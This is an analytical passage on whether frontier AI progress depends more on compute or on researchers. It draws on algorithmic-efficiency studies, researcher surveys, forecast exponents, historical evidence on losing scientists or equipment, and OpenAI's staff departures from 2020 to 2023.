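If an advance helps only large models, a lab needs a lot of compute both to discover it and to benefit from it. Josephson and four colleagues at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, looked at how common such advances have been. They followed several families of language models from about 2017 and separated compute-independent advances, which help small models as well as large ones, from compute-dependent advances. The compute-dependent ones help only with a lot of compute, and do little for small models or even make them worse.

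The XLab team classed layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, as compute-independent because it appears in models of all sizes. Multi-query attention saves memory, but when it appeared in 2019, researchers tried it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. Its value became clear only as models grew.

The team then tested some of the advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the full model. For each advance, they measured how much more compute the model would need to reach the same loss without it. Three compute-independent advances together gave the same gain as 3.5 times the compute, while multi-query attention brought no gain in training. For the Transformer itself, they used earlier estimates of a gain equivalent to 10 to 50 times the compute at large scale. Josephson concludes that compute-dependent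 advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain.

That percentage looks too high. Efficiency gains multiply, so comparing them on a logarithmic scale makes more sense. On that scale, the Transformer's 10- to 50-fold gain would account for 65% to 76% of the combined gain, and the three smaller advances would account for the rest.

A bigger problem is that the experiments all used one small model. They can show that an advance does little at that size, but not that it does more at a larger one. The XLab team relied on published work for that second claim. The experiments also held the training data fixed and left out post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains.

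Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few labs can afford full-size runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. Both could be right, since good judgement lets a lab find methods that work at large scale without testing everything at full size, but the tests it does need still take more chips than most other organisations have.

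Gundlach and colleagues supplied much of the missing evidence by testing models of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, as the XLab team had proposed. By contrast, undoing four later improvements to the Transformer made it less efficient by about the same factor at every size.

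They then extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and estimated that methods had become about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes whose benefit depends on compute, and the move to Transformers was by far the larger. At small scale, all the changes they tested combined gave less than a tenfold gain.

The other big change came in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, in work on a model called Chinchilla. Kaplan and colleagues had published the original rule in 2020, and it recommended too little data. Researchers later traced the error partly to the small size of the original experiments and partly to how Kaplan's team had counted parameters and set the learning rate. Either more compute or a better experimental design might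 have exposed the mistake sooner.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore agree with the XLab study on the main point, and their evidence is better, but it still depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, noted that the tests stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale they were meant to explain. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the total considerably.

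If the result holds, it also complicates the sixfold estimate, which assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Suppose labs had invented nothing after the Transformer and had only trained larger ones each year. The Transformers' advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing, and anyone using LSTMs as the baseline would have recorded steady algorithmic progress. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of ever larger models gains 63% in efficiency a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it improves twofold once and then stops improving. Some of the gains that researchers have attributed to new methods may therefore have come from older methods that help more as compute grows.

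This can't be the whole explanation for recent progress. Epoch AI points out that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute, which fits Kaplan's account of Claude. The study by Gundlach and colleagues covers progress only up to 2023, before reasoning models appeared, and compute-dependent changes may have mattered less since then.

### How much of it was data

Better data may explain much of the gain that researchers attribute to algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains overlapped, so the newest recipe and data together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, compared with the 44 times expected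 from multiplying the two gains.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of that work went into keeping very large runs stable and fitting them into memory, and its benefits hardly show up in small tests. Better filtering of training data may also help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

The result still matters for departures, because data work depends less on rare insight than designing a new architecture does. A team can filter the text in several ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that works best. Labs also buy data from suppliers, and Epoch AI notes that one of them, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. A lab that lost a famous researcher could continue most of this work as long as it had engineers, money and chips for the tests.

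### From methods to the people who find them

Labs adopt methods from each other, which makes losing researchers less dangerous than it would be if each lab had to discover all its own. At sixfold annual progress, a lab that discovered nothing and adopted every advance three months late would need 57% more training compute than the leaders to match them. With a six-month lag, it would need about 2.4 times as much compute as the leaders. A lab whose methods stood still for a year would need six times as much.

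The leading labs seem to have access to similar methods. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or less than five months of progress. Some labs may have made up for worse methods with more compute, and others may have made the same discoveries independently. But the gaps would probably be larger if one lab had important methods that the others could neither copy nor rediscover.

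The clearest case is the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and OpenAI used to build its GPT models. This one team's idea produced most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and Google's rivals benefited as well as Google. Labs publish much less now, so new methods probably spread more slowly. They also spread when researchers change jobs, so a departure can narrow a lab's lead by helping its competitors, even if the lab's own research continues at the same pace.

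The frontier as a whole can't use a method until somebody finds it. Estimates of past progress can't show how much later the Transformer would have appeared if its inventors had left the field in 2016. The delay would have been a few months if another team was about to find it, but could have been years otherwise.

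## What AI researchers say limits them

Several groups have asked AI researchers what limits their work. Their answers can cover things that data on past models can't show, such as which ideas they dropped for lack of chips and which projects never began because nobody good enough was free. But the large surveys mostly reached people who don't build frontier models, and the surveys that did reach frontier staff were very small.

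### A survey from before ChatGPT

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, ran the largest survey in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. It asked AI researchers in the US about their projects, their use of compute and what had held them back. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) drew on a list of about 31,000 people, most of whom had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Of these, 410 completed the survey and another 123 completed part of it. Two-thirds of those who finished worked in universities and 29% in industry.

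Survey respondents mostly put talent ahead of compute. About 90% called "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their project's budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute.

The 90% figure is weak evidence that skilled people are scarce, because almost every research project needs them and almost everyone will call skill important either way. The budget question is better because respondents said how they would spend a bit more money. But many academics use university machines that are already paid for, so they would naturally spend extra money on people. And when CSET asked what the government could usefully provide, 268 respondents chose compute and 148 chose technical staff.

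Respondents also reported that, over the previous two years, they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers than for lack of compute, but had revised projects about equally often for each reason. About 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, yet 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Perhaps a lack of researchers tends to stop projects that a lack of compute would only make smaller.

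But people may not notice a limit they have learned to work around. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who chooses projects this way will rarely reject one for lack of chips, even if they could have done much more with extra chips.

Heavy users of compute worried more than other respondents about having enough of it in future, and more often changed their plans for lack of it. They also more often made compute their top budget priority, according to CSET's 2023 summary of the results. These respondents most resemble frontier researchers, but only loosely. The threshold for the top group in the analysis was 50,000 chip-hours on a person's most compute-intensive project, about 1/600 of what the final training of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was limiting progress on large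 general-purpose models at the time, but they think this affected only a small minority of AI researchers, which includes the people at frontier labs.

CSET also asked what had driven AI progress over the past decade and what would drive it over the next. The table gives the share of respondents who strongly agreed with each answer.

| Driver of progress | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
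| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

So far, the respondents look right about algorithms but probably wrong about compute. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better methods. But finding those methods takes a lot of compute, and labs now use far more of it for experiments than for final training runs. Few people in the summer of 2022 were planning for research on that scale.

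### Five researchers with 900 times the help

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that AI had fully automated their company. Each employee would have 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, giving the company 900 times as much research labour while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

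Most of the five interviewees said that the time needed to run experiments would limit them most. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. They also expected the extra labour to get more out of each chip by removing subtle bugs, stopping failed experiments early and planning better ones. One interviewee thought that talent limited fine-tuning more than compute did, because adapting a trained model with a little more training uses so little compute.

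Their forecasts ranged from three years of normal progress in two years to 60 years of progress in three. The average was roughly a fivefold speed-up, according to *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress called AI 2027. If 900 times as much labour makes progress only five times as fast, the implied exponent on labour is 0.24, because 900^0.24 is about 5. With the same exponent, a lab that lost half its research labour would slow by only 15%.

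That probably understates the damage, because if people and chips are complements, the first losses of labour hurt more than an enormous surplus helps. The scenario also makes compute look scarce by design, since a lab with 900 times as much of everything except chips would be limited by chips even if its real problem today was a shortage of good researchers. The remark about the backlog is more useful because it describes what was already happening.

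The interviewees also disagreed about how much better anyone could get at choosing experiments. Estimates of the gain from better-designed experiments ranged from 10% to fivefold. One interviewee thought that many people were already good at choosing them and that noisy results limited how much better they could get. If so, a lab can replace a researcher known for good judgement with any other competent one. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better could matter a great deal.

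Forethought found the five through its own professional contacts and warns that their views probably best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

### Where the exponent of 0.43 comes from

Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for algorithmic progress Tadepalli used, expects algorithmic progress to be about half as fast if the same researchers have a fifth of the compute. An exponent of 0.5 on compute gives a slowdown of 5^0.5, or 2.2 times. From the AI 2027 forecast, Greenblatt also inferred an exponent of 0.43, implying a slowdown of 5^0.43, or 2.0 times.

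Kokotajlo and Lifland had imagined a lab whose staff all worked 30 times as fast with the same chips. Each worker would then have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work, as that worker experienced it. They estimated that this shortage would cut the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, so the lab would progress about seven times as fast as before instead of 30 times. If c is the exponent on compute, then:

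30 × 30^(−c) = 7, so 30^(1 − c) = 7, which gives 1 − c = 0.57 and c = 0.43

Much of this exponent is judgement, although people often describe it as a survey result. Kokotajlo and Lifland started from two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected ten times as much compute to speed up their research by 1.2 to 2 times. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median speed-up of 1.18 times. The same six thought they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their compute, although individual answers ranged from 20% to no slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that frontier research needs more compute than these researchers' work does, and lowered the 60% to 40%.

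Without that adjustment, the exponent would be about 0.22, and losing four-fifths of the compute would make progress only 1.4 times slower. The adjustment was in the right direction, since safety research often needs fewer chips, but nobody measured how large it should have been.

Estimating the effect of departures also requires an exponent for the number of workers. Departures leave fewer people thinking at the same speed, so the 0.57 exponent for faster workers is too high. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that 30 times as many workers would speed up progress only threefold, which gives an exponent of 0.32.

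With these exponents, a 30% compute shortfall would slow algorithmic progress by 14%. A lab would have to lose about 38% of its researchers, chosen at random, for the same slowdown. With the unadjusted compute exponent of 0.22, the shortfall would slow progress by 8%, as much as losing about 22% of researchers.

Departures aren't random, though, and rivals try hardest to hire the best researchers. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher, rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 for choosing experiments well. Nobody seems to have published a larger survey of frontier staff on this question in 2025 or 2026.

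Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a lab's actual mix of staff lies halfway, in proportional terms, between those two extremes. If every researcher became a median one, the lab would progress at 40% of its usual pace (1 ÷ 2.5), which is also their figure for a lab that lost 90% of its compute. Both losses would be catastrophic, and far larger than ordinary departures or chip shortages.

### When the shortage also reaches training

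Greenblatt's estimate covers only algorithmic progress, but a severe compute shortage would also shrink the final training runs. The post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a newer forecasting model to estimate that a lab with a tenth of its R&D compute would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown would be closer to five times if the cut came two years before AI fully automated coding. An exponent of 0.43 alone would give a slowdown of only 2.7 times.

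The extra slowdown arises because a lab with less training compute needs more efficient methods to reach the same capability, and further improvements become harder to find. The post's argument leads to this formula for the slowdown, N:

N = 10^((c + β)/(1 + β))

Here c is again the exponent on compute, and β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is zero, only the research slowdown matters. As β grows, N approaches 10, the full size of the cut. With c at 0.43 and β at 1, the slowdown would be 5.2-fold. The model's own value for c comes partly from a poll of AI researchers, so it still depends on their guesses about their work.

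Earlier forecasts gave little weight to experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the AI 2027 timelines model treated labour as the only input to better software. Adding compute for experiments made the expected arrival of an AI that outperforms the best human coders about a year later.

Labs more often face slower growth in compute than a sudden cut. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. This effect is larger than the one Greenblatt describes, but it comes from a lasting change in growth, while Greenblatt compares two levels of compute at a given moment.

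### SlowCorp

A 2025 thought experiment compares two imaginary AI labs with about the same total compute but different amounts of labour. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip) and a year to work. SlowCorp has only a week and 800 people, none better than the median at today's frontier labs, but its 500 million H100s can do about as much computing in that week as NormalCorp's can in a year.

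Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. The comparison was mainly meant to argue the reverse, that a lab with faster and better AI researchers would progress much faster even without more chips. But it also suggests that a lack of people and time can severely slow a lab that has plenty of compute.

The guess adds little to Greenblatt's other estimates. With an exponent of 0.5 on compute and 0.25 on headcount, SlowCorp's week would be worth just under five weeks at NormalCorp, or 9% of NormalCorp's year. The guess is reasonable if you accept those exponents, but there is little other reason to believe it.

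One good objection in the comments was that labs have adapted to their current mix of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher and couldn't finish a normal pre-training run, which takes longer than a week. If labs had always worked under these conditions, they would have learned to train models in a day and automated much more of their testing. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much. The same reasoning suggests that losing people or chips suddenly does more harm than losing the same number gradually, because the lab has less time to adapt.

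Another objection is that labs already balance their spending on salaries and chips, so today's mix would be unusually good and moving far from it in either direction would bring disappointing results. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because research has kept working well as its compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, and because labs can't simply pay more to get much faster or better people.

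AI researchers keep asking for more compute, but they don't pay for the chips they use at work, so they would probably ask for more even if their lab's money were better spent on hiring. This weakens an objection someone raised in a discussion of a similar example. They argued that a lab with very slow researchers would have more chips than it could write experiments for, and that real labs can't be in that position because their researchers keep asking for more.

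### How many researchers would have to quit

Coelho, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked roughly how many technical AI researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI progress over the next year. Coelho later clarified that the people quitting could be the best researchers from all the top labs, chosen with knowledge of each one's record, and that the labs could hire replacements immediately. This question is better than most because it covers the whole frontier and excludes moves between labs.

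The answers were not well informed, as one respondent admitted. That person assumed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would soon have 25,000 employees between them and that the top 1% did far more than the rest, and arrived at a range of 100 to 1,000 people. Coelho, replying to a different analysis, suggested assuming 10,000 researchers, of whom the best 20% do 80% of the work.

If contributions follow a Pareto distribution, the standard curve with this 80/20 property, the top fraction p of researchers accounts for p^0.139 of all contributions. The top 100 researchers would then do 53% of the work.

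If progress were proportional to the work done, about 70 departures would halve it. But progress also depends on compute. With the exponent of 0.57 on labour from the AI 2027 figures, halving progress would take about 800 departures, and with the exponent of 0.32 for headcount, about 4,000. Hiring replacements would raise all three numbers.

Even these numbers may be too low, because the curve exaggerates how much the very best people contribute. On that curve, one researcher would account for more than a quarter of all frontier progress. Nobody knows how contributions are really distributed, and Coelho hoped that someone with inside knowledge would describe it. But at least hundreds of carefully chosen researchers would probably have to leave the field to halve the pace of progress. Greenblatt estimates that losing four-fifths of the chips would have the same effect.

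### Judging one's own importance

Researchers who say that talent matters most are also saying that they and their colleagues matter most. The eight insiders had a particular reason to believe that exceptional people are worth a lot, since their employers pay such people highly. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of four before seeing the insiders' answers, and the median answer was more than 50% higher.

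But researchers also have reasons to exaggerate the need for compute. Teams inside a lab compete for chips, and a team may get more by saying it is short of them, but not by admitting it has run out of good ideas. It is also more comfortable for researchers to blame a late project on a shortage of chips than on their own poor judgement. There is no reason to expect these opposing biases to cancel out.

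People can misjudge their productivity even when they have nothing to gain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a study by the evaluation group METR in which people consistently overestimated how much AI tools were speeding up their work. Predicting the effect of a tenfold cut in compute, or a 900-fold increase in labour, is much harder than judging a change one has just experienced, as those people were doing. Forethought's interviewees also gave separate estimates for fixing bugs, choosing better experiments and other improvements. Kokotajlo and Lifland found that multiplying these estimates gave an average speed-up of about 14 times, nearly three times the figure the same people gave when asked directly.

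Even an accurate answer about one person's work may not apply to the frontier as a whole. A researcher who loses most of their chips can still learn from colleagues' experiments, but if every lab lost most of its chips, everyone would have far fewer results to learn from. Colleagues can also cover for one person who leaves, but not for hundreds who leave at once. Researchers have lived through only small losses, so their answers are most likely to underestimate the effects of large ones.

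## Evidence from the history of science on losing people and losing equipment

Between 1933 and 1945, German universities lost scientists and buildings on a scale that no AI lab has experienced. The Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or politically unwelcome, and Allied bombers later wrecked many university buildings. Some departments lost mainly people and others mainly buildings, so researchers can compare the two kinds of loss. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing people did more harm, and for longer.

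### Dismissals and bombs

Good departments attract both scientists and money, so a simple comparison would show that well-staffed, well-equipped departments do more research, but not why. Comparing AI labs poses the same problem, since people tend to leave labs that are doing badly. Waldinger needed losses unrelated to how well a department's research was going.

The dismissals come close to this. Officials dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, so a department's losses depended on who happened to work there. Some of the worst-hit departments were unusual because they had been among the best in the world. But Waldinger could compare how each department's record changed with the change over the same years at departments that lost few people or none.

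The bombing of university departments was even closer to random. Allied bombers aimed at cities, factories and railways, and they often missed, so it was mostly luck whether a bomb hit the chemistry institute or the physics institute nearby.

Waldinger measured a department's output by the papers its scientists published in leading journals, and gave more weight to papers that other scientists cited often. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a unit based on how much departments differ from one another), and losing 10% of its physical capital lowered it by 0.05. If departments' output followed a bell curve, a median department would fall to about the 42nd percentile after the first loss and about the 48th after the second. Bombed departments recovered in the long run, but departments that had lost scientists did not.

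Losing a star scientist reduced output by much more. Waldinger attributes this to recruitment, because stars are key to attracting other successful scientists. A department that loses one may appoint a weaker successor, who then attracts weaker colleagues, which would also explain why the damage lasted. In earlier work on the same dismissals, Waldinger found no wider effect on the colleagues who stayed at a university, so the lasting harm probably came from later hiring.

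In the short run, then, losing 10% of the people did four times as much harm as losing 10% of the physical capital. That ratio corresponds to weights of about 0.2 on capital and 0.8 on labour in the CES function. With those weights and an elasticity of 1, losing about 9% of its effective research labour would set a department back as much as losing 30% of its equipment. With a weight of 0.7 on compute, which is plausible for a frontier lab today, the equivalent loss of labour was 56%.

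Part of the gap between 9% and 56% may come from how Waldinger's two shocks worked. If the dismissed scientists were better than average, a department that lost 10% of its staff lost more than 10% of its talent. A bomb could ruin a building but leave some of its instruments and most of its books usable, or the staff could move them to safety beforehand. Both effects would overstate the importance of people relative to equipment. But most of the gap probably reflects a real difference between the two kinds of research. A mathematician in 1935 needed a library and a desk, and even many experimental physicists worked with equipment that a university workshop could build, but nobody can train a frontier model with such modest resources.

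### Equipment that money can't quickly replace

More recent science depends more on equipment, and some equipment losses have had lasting effects. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2021), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied scientists whose laboratories suffered fires, floods or explosions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment and materials, built up over time for a particular line of research, published substantially less afterwards, and the reduction persisted. Those who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly.

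AI chips are generic in this sense. Nvidia chips of the same model are interchangeable, so a lab that lost a thousand could carry on as before once it replaced them. A lab's specialised capital is its code, training data, records of past experiments and partly trained models. Neither a chip shortage nor a departure destroys any of these, although a departing researcher may be the only person who understands some of the code.

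Scientists who lose generic equipment recover quickly because they can buy more of it. A lab whose supplier has sold out for the year can't, so its compute shortage lasts as long as the supplier's backlog. A bombed department was in a similar position until it could rebuild. The evidence on recovery therefore depends heavily on how easy the lost equipment was to replace. Although the comparison seems to suggest that labs should recover quickly from compute shortages, it is less informative about shortages that affect every buyer at once.

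### When a leading scientist dies

The dismissals removed many people at once, whereas AI labs more often lose a few well-known ones. The best evidence on individual losses comes from the life sciences. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. It followed their co-authors on medical school faculties and matched each with a similar scientist whose eminent co-author hadn't died.

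The co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8%, with each paper weighted by how often other scientists cite its journal. The decline became statistically significant only after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovering. Papers that the co-authors wrote without the star also declined, so unfinished joint projects explain only part of the loss at most.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang then tested several explanations. If stars mainly helped their co-authors get money, those whose star had sat on grant committees or received the most funding should have suffered more, but they didn't. Working at the same institution as the star made no clear difference either. Co-authors who worked on the most similar topics lost 12.2%, and those whose star had been heavily cited also lost more than the rest. The most likely explanation is that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. The evidence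 is circumstantial, though, and stars may have helped in ways the data didn't capture, such as influencing journal editors.

The average star had 47 of these co-authors. If they were equally productive, a 5% to 8% decline in their output would equal the loss of between two and four of them. That is a large effect for one death, but in a lab with 1,000 equally productive researchers it would be less than 0.4% of effective research labour, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. Even if the 47 were each ten times as productive as their average colleague, the indirect loss would be no more than about 3%.

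This estimate may be too low for a researcher who runs a team. The study covered other faculty members, most of whom had their own laboratories, and left out the students and junior researchers in the star's laboratory. People who work for a research leader every day probably depend on that leader's judgement more than a co-author at another university does.

### Newcomers after a death

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) later found that a star scientist's death may not harm the field, even if it harms the star's collaborators. The study used a larger group of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003. It divided their work into 3,076 narrow subfields and compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

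After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers before the death, so the increase from everyone else made up for the decline within five years. Overall, the subfields produced slightly more papers than they otherwise would have, but the difference was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

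The collaborators' decline looks much larger here than in the earlier study, mainly because the 20.7% covers only work in the star's subfield, while the 5% to 8% covers everything a co-author wrote. Many collaborators presumably moved to other topics.

Outsiders published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, but no more that ranked in the bottom quarter. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and often didn't cite the star. They had apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous scientist on that scientist's own subject, rather than because the star controlled grants or journals. Fewer came where the star's former collaborators still held influential positions or formed a close-knit group, although these differences were less certain.

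But the newcomers wrote more in the dead star's subfield and less in the subfields where they would otherwise have worked, so their total output didn't rise. This shift was largest where the star's work had been losing momentum. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin point out that a star's last few years are a poor guide to the value of the whole career, so their results don't imply that science would have been better off without these people.

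Something similar could happen inside an AI lab. A famous researcher attracts colleagues and chips to a favoured approach, and junior staff may hesitate to propose a rival one. When the researcher leaves, managers can give the chips to another project. If the old approach was becoming less promising, the lab may speed up. However, moving chips adds no compute, just as the newcomers in the life sciences added no research overall, so the lab gains only if the new project is better than the old one.

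The study gives two reasons to be careful with this comparison. First, most biomedical researchers work in small, fairly independent groups, and the study warns against applying its findings to fields with a different structure. Second, where research needs large, scarce equipment, what happens after a star's death probably depends on who controls access to that equipment. At an AI lab, a few managers decide who gets the chips, so an outsider with a good idea but no chips can't just start working on it. The nearest equivalent in the data was clinical trials, which also need a large infrastructure. Estimates for subfields that rely heavily on trials were similar to those for other subfields, but there were too few such subfields to be confident.

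### Losing an ordinary colleague

Most people who leave AI labs aren't stars. The best evidence on more typical researchers comes from inventors at American companies and other employers. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used patent records and tax data to identify 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They compared the surviving co-inventors with the co-inventors of similar inventors who hadn't died.

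Eight years after the inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors were earning 4% less and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. Most of the decline in patents came from lost joint inventions, but the survivors' other work suffered too. The effect was larger for those who had worked closely with the inventor. Colleagues at the same firm who had never co-invented with that person showed no such decline, so general disruption at the firm is an unlikely cause.

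Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss to team-specific capital, the skills and knowledge that are useful only when particular people work together. They tested whether some pairs simply suit each other from the start, but the evidence better fitted gradual learning, in which a pair becomes more productive over several projects and a survivor has to start again with someone new. A lab should therefore lose much less when a researcher who joined last month leaves than when an equally talented member of a long-established team does.

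The sample had about three surviving co-inventors for each inventor who died. If all were equally productive, a 15% decline for each of the three would add up to a little less than half of one inventor's output. On that basis, a lab that lost 5% of its researchers could lose about 7% of its effective research labour. With a weight of 0.7 on compute and an elasticity of 1, this would slow progress about as much as a 3% compute shortfall. Headcounts understate the effect of departures, but for ordinary staff the correction isn't large enough to change the comparison with compute.

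### Poached researchers

AI researchers who join a rival keep working, whereas scientists who die are lost to everyone. The dismissals Waldinger studied fall between these cases, because many of the expelled scientists continued their careers in Britain or the United States. The study measured the damage to their old departments rather than to science as a whole, so it is a reasonable guide to what one lab loses when rivals hire its staff, but a poor guide to what frontier AI research loses overall.

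A researcher's move to a rival lab may disrupt former colleagues' work almost as much as a death would. A biologist who changes universities can still publish, answer emails and write papers with former colleagues. But a researcher who moves from Google DeepMind to OpenAI usually can't discuss unpublished work with the old team, and any joint projects end. The decline that Azoulay, Jaravel and their colleagues found among collaborators after a death could therefore also follow departures from AI labs.

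Sometimes a researcher's teammates move too, as when two of John Jumper's former AlphaFold colleagues followed him to Anthropic. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers had gone bankrupt. Those who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. But people who had worked together before were likely to move to a new firm together, and inventors in teams that did so became more productive. A lab that hires a whole team can therefore gain much of the team-specific capital that the old lab loses. This is the worst kind of departure for the old lab, but it probably slows frontier AI less than if the same people left one by one for different employers.

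Replacing people is also easier for AI labs than it was for German universities. The Nazi government barred many of the best candidates from academic posts, and others did not want to work in Germany. A professor appointed in the 1930s could also hold the post for decades. AI labs recruit internationally, pay very well and can replace a disappointing hire within a year. The damage from departures should therefore fade faster than it did in Germany, unless a lab's reputation becomes so bad that good people stop applying. In that case, Waldinger's finding about stars and recruitment would be the most relevant result in these studies, because losing a few people could gradually lower the quality of the lab's new hires.

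The timing is harder to apply to AI. Life scientists' output took three or four years to fall noticeably after a star collaborator's death, perhaps because they were still using the star's last ideas or spending existing grants. Ideas go out of date faster in AI, and labs don't wait years for the next grant, so the decline should come sooner. But if the delay is even a quarter as long, the drop in colleagues' output would take nine months to a year to appear.

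## OpenAI's losses of staff from 2020 to 2024

If losing senior researchers slows a lab after about a year, the effects should be visible at OpenAI by now. Some of its most important researchers left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. In November 2023, almost all its staff threatened to leave, and in 2024 its chief scientist, chief technology officer and chief research officer left within five months.

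### The group that founded Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a new project. Amodei worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and set the company's research direction with Ilya Sutskever. The project became Anthropic, whose other founders included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had studied how language models improve with more compute. OpenAI had published GPT-3 seven months earlier and was losing many of the people best placed to build its successor.

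OpenAI kept releasing new systems after the exits. CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and the image generator DALL·E came out in January 2021, although researchers must have done most of that work before the exits. Codex, which writes computer code, followed in August 2021, DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and ChatGPT that November. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, some 20 months after Amodei left. OpenAI released it in March 2023.

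GPT-4 took longer to develop than GPT-3, which had come 15 months after GPT-2. At that pace, the next model would have been due in August 2021, a year before GPT-4 finished training. Losing Amodei's group may explain part of that year. But larger models also needed larger computing clusters, and OpenAI had to rework its systems to run clusters of 7,500 computers by 2021, according to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors. In April 2022 Google published better results than GPT-3's with a model called PaLM, so frontier AI kept improving even though OpenAI lost its lead for a time.

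The people who left knew how to build GPT-3, but so did many who stayed, including Jakub Pachocki, now chief scientist, and Alec Radford, the first author of the papers on the first two GPT models. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI had grasped the importance of scale by around 2017 and increasingly built its research around a few directions that would benefit from more compute. By the end of 2020, OpenAI's strategy no longer depended on the people who were leaving.

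Anthropic took longer to rival OpenAI than its founders' talent might suggest. It had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it. The first public version came out on the same day as GPT-4 and was weaker. In March 2024, a little over three years after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most of the tests for which Anthropic published results.

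During those years Anthropic also had to find chips. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) report in *TPUv7* that Google invested in Anthropic early, accepting a non-voting stake capped at 15%, because it wanted other companies to use TPUs, its own AI chips. Anthropic could use them well partly because it had hired people from Google who knew the chips. It therefore needed both chips and staff from outside, and the experienced staff made the chips more valuable.

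### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its compute, offered jobs to both men and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to bring him back.

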